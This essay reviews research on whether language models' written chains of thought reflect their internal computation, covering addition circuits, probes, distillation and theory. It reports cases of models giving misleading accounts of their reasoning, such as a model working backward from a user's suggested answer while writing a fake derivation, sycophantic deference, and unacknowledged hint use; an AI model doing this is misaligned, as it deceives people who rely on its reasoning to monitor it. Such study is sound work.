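For example, if a model explains that it judged a film review negative because of the word "dull", the predictor can expect a different verdict when that word is removed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that explanations did help with prediction in an evaluation of 18 frontier models. But an explanation can pass this test by identifying the features that matter, even if the model didn't take the steps described.

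Training can also make traces more complete. In one example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a user's opinion led a model to answer "no" to a moral question that it would otherwise have answered "yes". Before training, its trace didn't mention the opinion. Afterward, the trace included reasons for "yes", a statement that the model was deferring to the user, and a final answer of "no".

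Developers rarely publish enough information to judge whether their models' chains of thought reflect the thinking behind the answers. As of November 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness tests, but in different ways, and that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added two-digit numbers. They described this activity in terms of *features*, patterns that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how these features influenced each other as the model produced its answer.

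For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at the same time. One path estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other used only the last digits, and found from something like a memorized table that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the traced computation involved no carrying. The researchers propose that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add separately, as training kept whatever internal computation worked.

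The researchers also checked that the table features do what they seem to do. The feature for a 6 and a 9 was active in other settings, including a journal citation where the model was about to predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Other models also use unusual methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a model that multiplies pairs of digits using a geometric operation that no one programmed.

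The addition study is strong evidence against accepting a model's account of itself without checking it. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model answered in one word and described its method only afterward. If it had written out the carrying first, its answer might have depended on what it wrote.

The same researchers did examine some reasoning that came before the answer. In one problem the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its internal activity showed that it did compute the square root of 64. In another it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4, but internally it had worked backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the cosine the model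 wrote changed too, but the square root stayed the same whatever the user suggested.

Both traces look like ordinary reasoning, so a student trained on them couldn't tell which one to trust. But the researchers chose examples where their method gave clear results, so these cases don't show how common either kind of trace is.

### Answers that come before the working

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS and found a counterpart to the pupil who remembers that 12 × 13 is 156. They trained a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer partway through a trace. They also used another language model to read the same part of the trace and identify which answer, if any, the text had reached.

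On questions that mostly test recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates, which is close to zero if the text reveals the answer as quickly as it becomes available inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident shortened the reasoning by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

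They also tested smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the recall questions, the probe could read R1's answer soon after R1 began to reason. For the distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy stayed level for most of the trace and rose near the end. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

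This suggests that R1 often already had its answer while it was writing out steps, whereas its students needed the steps to reach theirs. If so, a student may learn to use a procedure that its teacher only wrote out. The student's trace would then be more faithful than the teacher's because the student relied on the steps, and its thinking would differ from the teacher's for the same reason. Alternatively, the probe may just be worse at finding an early answer in a small model.

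Decisions can also come early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering the internal activity the probes relied on reversed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new one, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended photographs they had not picked.

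### Computations that have to pass through the text

Probes show when an answer is available inside the model, but not whether the answer depends on the trace. To test this, researchers change the trace. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut off the traces of Claude models, added mistakes to them or reworded them. According to Young, they found the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted hints inside the reasoning of three models and generated 45,000 responses. As the title indicates, the hints influenced the responses, but the models did not acknowledge it.

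In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why some answers have to depend on the text. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps of computation per token, however long the problem is. It can take more sequential steps only by writing a token and reading it back in. Filler text lets it do more calculations in parallel, but can't carry the result of one calculation forward to the next.

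Suppose there are five cups in a row, and each move rearranges them in one of 60 permitted ways. After a long list of random moves, the model has to say which of the 60 rearrangements they amount to overall. It can solve this by writing down the combined result after every move. He and colleagues define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any computation with a fixed number of steps can reach. For this task the ceiling is no better than guessing, which is 1/60 or about 1.7%, once the list is long enough. They prove that if someone replaces the trace with anything that doesn't depend on its content,

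accuracy without the content ≤ ceiling.

A model that always solves the task with its trace must therefore lose at least 98.3 percentage points of accuracy without it. The researchers trained small transformers on such tasks, and the models behaved as predicted. They solved lists of every length tested when they could use their traces, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the traces.

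A second theorem concerns imitation. Let η measure how far an imitator's traces are from the model's own, from 0 if it writes exactly the same traces with the same probabilities to 1 if they never overlap. If the imitator uses only a fixed number of steps to write a whole trace, then

η ≥ accuracy − ceiling,

so for the cups it would be at least 0.983. A student that reproduces the demonstrator's traces on new, long lists therefore can't be copying only the style. It has to build each part of the trace on earlier parts.

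This is the best argument that similar traces can come with similar thinking, but it applies only if the student's traces match the teacher's in content. Distillation reliably transfers superficial features, including how often a teacher writes "wait". The students trained on maze searches wrote text that looked like the search algorithm's logs, but the searches they wrote out were often invalid.

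He and colleagues also tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics. Erasing the finished trace lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the trace. However, a finished trace usually contains the answer, and when the researchers kept only the beginning of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models read their answers from the text, but not that each answer came from the steps written before it.

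Some of the general theory also rests on unproven assumptions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that written steps let transformers solve classes of problems that researchers believe, but have not proved, are harder than those transformers can solve without such steps. For one type of transformer, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of written steps needed for tasks such as multiplication grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

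The extra steps don't have to be words, either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that gain steps by running their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. Even when a transformer has to write down its intermediate results, He and colleagues point out that the text need not be readable or faithful. For example, the model could record the cups' arrangement in its own code.

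### Reasoning text that actions never read

A student can also benefit from training on reasoning text without using that text when it acts. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained robot and driving models. Each has a main network that can write text and an *action expert* that turns the main network's internal activity into movements. They compared three versions. The first trained without reasoning text. The second learned to write a short text, such as a description of the scene and a plan, which its action expert read before acting. In the third, called TacitVLA, the main network trained on the same text, but the action expert could not read it.

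| Test | No reasoning text | Actions read the text | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects in altered scenes | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving (scene score) | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Pressing a button the right number of times | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

In the first two tests, TacitVLA generated no text while acting, yet it did about as well as the version that wrote and read a plan first. The text must have helped by changing what the main network learned. Reading a plan before acting also gave the action expert no new information, because the main network wrote the plan from the same camera images and instructions that the action expert could already use. Skipping the plan cut the wait before each action in the object-handling test from 495 to 147 milliseconds.

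The button test is different because the robot has to remember how many times it has pressed. Both versions that trained on text kept a written list of completed steps, and their action experts could read the earlier entries. TacitVLA wrote each new entry while the robot was moving. The version without reasoning text had no such list, so its 7.7% reflects the lack of memory as well as the lack of training on text. The largest gain that Lu and colleagues report, 17.1 points on a set of four tasks that includes this one, also reflects both.

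Improvement after training on traces is therefore poor evidence that a student follows its traces. Similarly, the pupil may have developed a better sense of numbers from years of reciting long division, and may now use it without the recital. However, none of the three versions was trained on irrelevant text of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the text's content.

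A model may still follow its written reasoning when that reasoning is present. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports tests on navigation models that write their reasoning before they decide. The researchers kept the reasoning plausible but reversed the direction in its conclusion, to check that the model wasn't just copying phrases like "turn right" from the text. They conclude that the text causes the decision. However, the reversed conclusion still names a direction that the model could copy. The result is also compatible with TacitVLA's, since a model can respond to a written plan even if it doesn't need one.

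*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in a model's internal activity. It also describes experiments that could show otherwise, which would change the written trace while keeping the amount of step-by-step computation the same. Most experiments that shorten or remove a trace change both.

### Whether the words mean to the model what they mean to us

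Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that this text often improves answers and that people can sometimes make sense of it, but they object that nothing in the training requires the words to mean to the model what they mean to a reader. A trace may read like sensible working because the model learned from text by people who wrote down sensible working.

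In separate work on question answering, student models that learned from incorrect traces with correct answers did better than those that learned from correct traces. DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most useful for training a student model, but human participants rated them the least interpretable. Showing people a trace, or a summary of one, also made them more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct.

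They suggest treating the extra text as an addition to the question that makes the model more likely to solve it. If T is the task and A the added text, all that matters is that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

The added text could be gibberish and still satisfy this. In support, Kambhampati and colleagues point out that meaningless strings of characters can get models to ignore their safety training. They make an exception for commands to external tools, which the tools must be able to interpret.

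This is a good reason not to assume that a trace is faithful, but it doesn't show that traces are generally meaningless. A student can learn to ignore the meaning of irrelevant traces while other models use the meaning of theirs. The irrelevant traces that worked for mazes also failed for arithmetic word problems. When Claude worked out the square root of 64, its internal activity matched its words.

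The two sides also disagree about phrases like "aha". Kambhampati and colleagues say that such a word can't signal a sudden insight, because the model has no lasting internal state for the insight to change. Boppana and colleagues found that expressions of realization or reconsideration appeared almost only in responses where the probe detected large shifts in the model's confidence. These phrases are therefore probably not purely decorative, although the results were inconsistent on whether they occurred at the same moment as the shifts.

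Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that a model's text is a stored state that allows the next step to happen, rather than a description of the steps so far. They compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. Each time, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever they needed in order to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and would leave out most of the thinking in between.

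Their example is a program that calculates the *Catalan numbers*, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and appear in many counting problems. Each one is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

The program writes each number down and uses the list to calculate the next. It needs the list to get 42, but the list doesn't explain how it calculated that answer. Another program could add 10 to everything it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads the list. It would work just as well, but a reader who took its numbers literally would misunderstand it.

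This fits the theorems about the cups, which require the text to carry information but allow any code. The theorems don't show whether language models actually use private codes. Levy and colleagues suggest that they may not, because after training on so much human text, it may be easiest for a model to store its results in words with roughly their usual meanings. They leave this open, and also ask whether the same words can both store results efficiently for the model and give people a full explanation.

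### If all three premises are true

The Catalan numbers also show why the conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. Suppose a demonstrator calculates each number by adding products, as above, and writes down the results. A student learns to write the same list but gets each number by multiplying the previous one by a fraction. The last fraction is 18/6, and 14 × 18/6 is also 42. The demonstrator and the student are doing different calculations, even though the demonstrator's list records its intermediate results, the student's list is identical, and the student uses each number to get the next.

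A model does a great deal of computation for every token it writes, so no trace could include all of it. The missing products therefore do not by themselves show that the demonstrator's list was not a proper record of its thinking. If recording one's thinking means writing down the intermediate results, the argument shows at most that the student passes through the same results in the same order. If it means writing down all the computation, the first premise is false for every language model.

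The weaker conclusion is still useful. If a teacher and a pupil both follow the written steps to divide 156 by 12, most people would say they use the same method, even if the teacher recalls that 3 × 12 is 36 and the pupil counts up in twelves. Whether they are also strongly equivalent depends on which steps count as primitive.

Changing the trace can sometimes reveal the unwritten computation between the written results. Suppose an experimenter changes the 2 in the Catalan list to a 3 after both systems have written 14. The demonstrator would write 47 next because it uses the whole list, while the student would still write 42.

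Researchers have also compared the internal mechanisms of teachers and students, though mostly after distillation from a teacher's output probabilities instead of its reasoning. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) discusses evidence that a student can reproduce its teacher's predictions through different mechanisms, which may make it less reliable on unfamiliar problems. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares the language model GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. Some mechanisms survived much better than others. The mechanism for "greater than" comparisons still worked, but it had moved from the teacher's late layers, which the student lacks, into the student's upper layers.

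*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) bears more directly on the argument about traces. The researchers measured a mechanism in student models while the students processed their teacher's traces, and again while they wrote their own. In one family of students, the two measurements were close, so the mechanism was not just an effect of reading the teacher's words. In another family, too few of the students' own traces were complete for a fair comparison.

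A more direct approach is to train the student on the teacher's internal activity as well as its outputs. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) reports that this can transfer mechanisms, and that the resulting students outperform those trained on outputs alone. However, this approach requires access to the teacher's internal activity, which a learner with only the teacher's written reasoning does not have.
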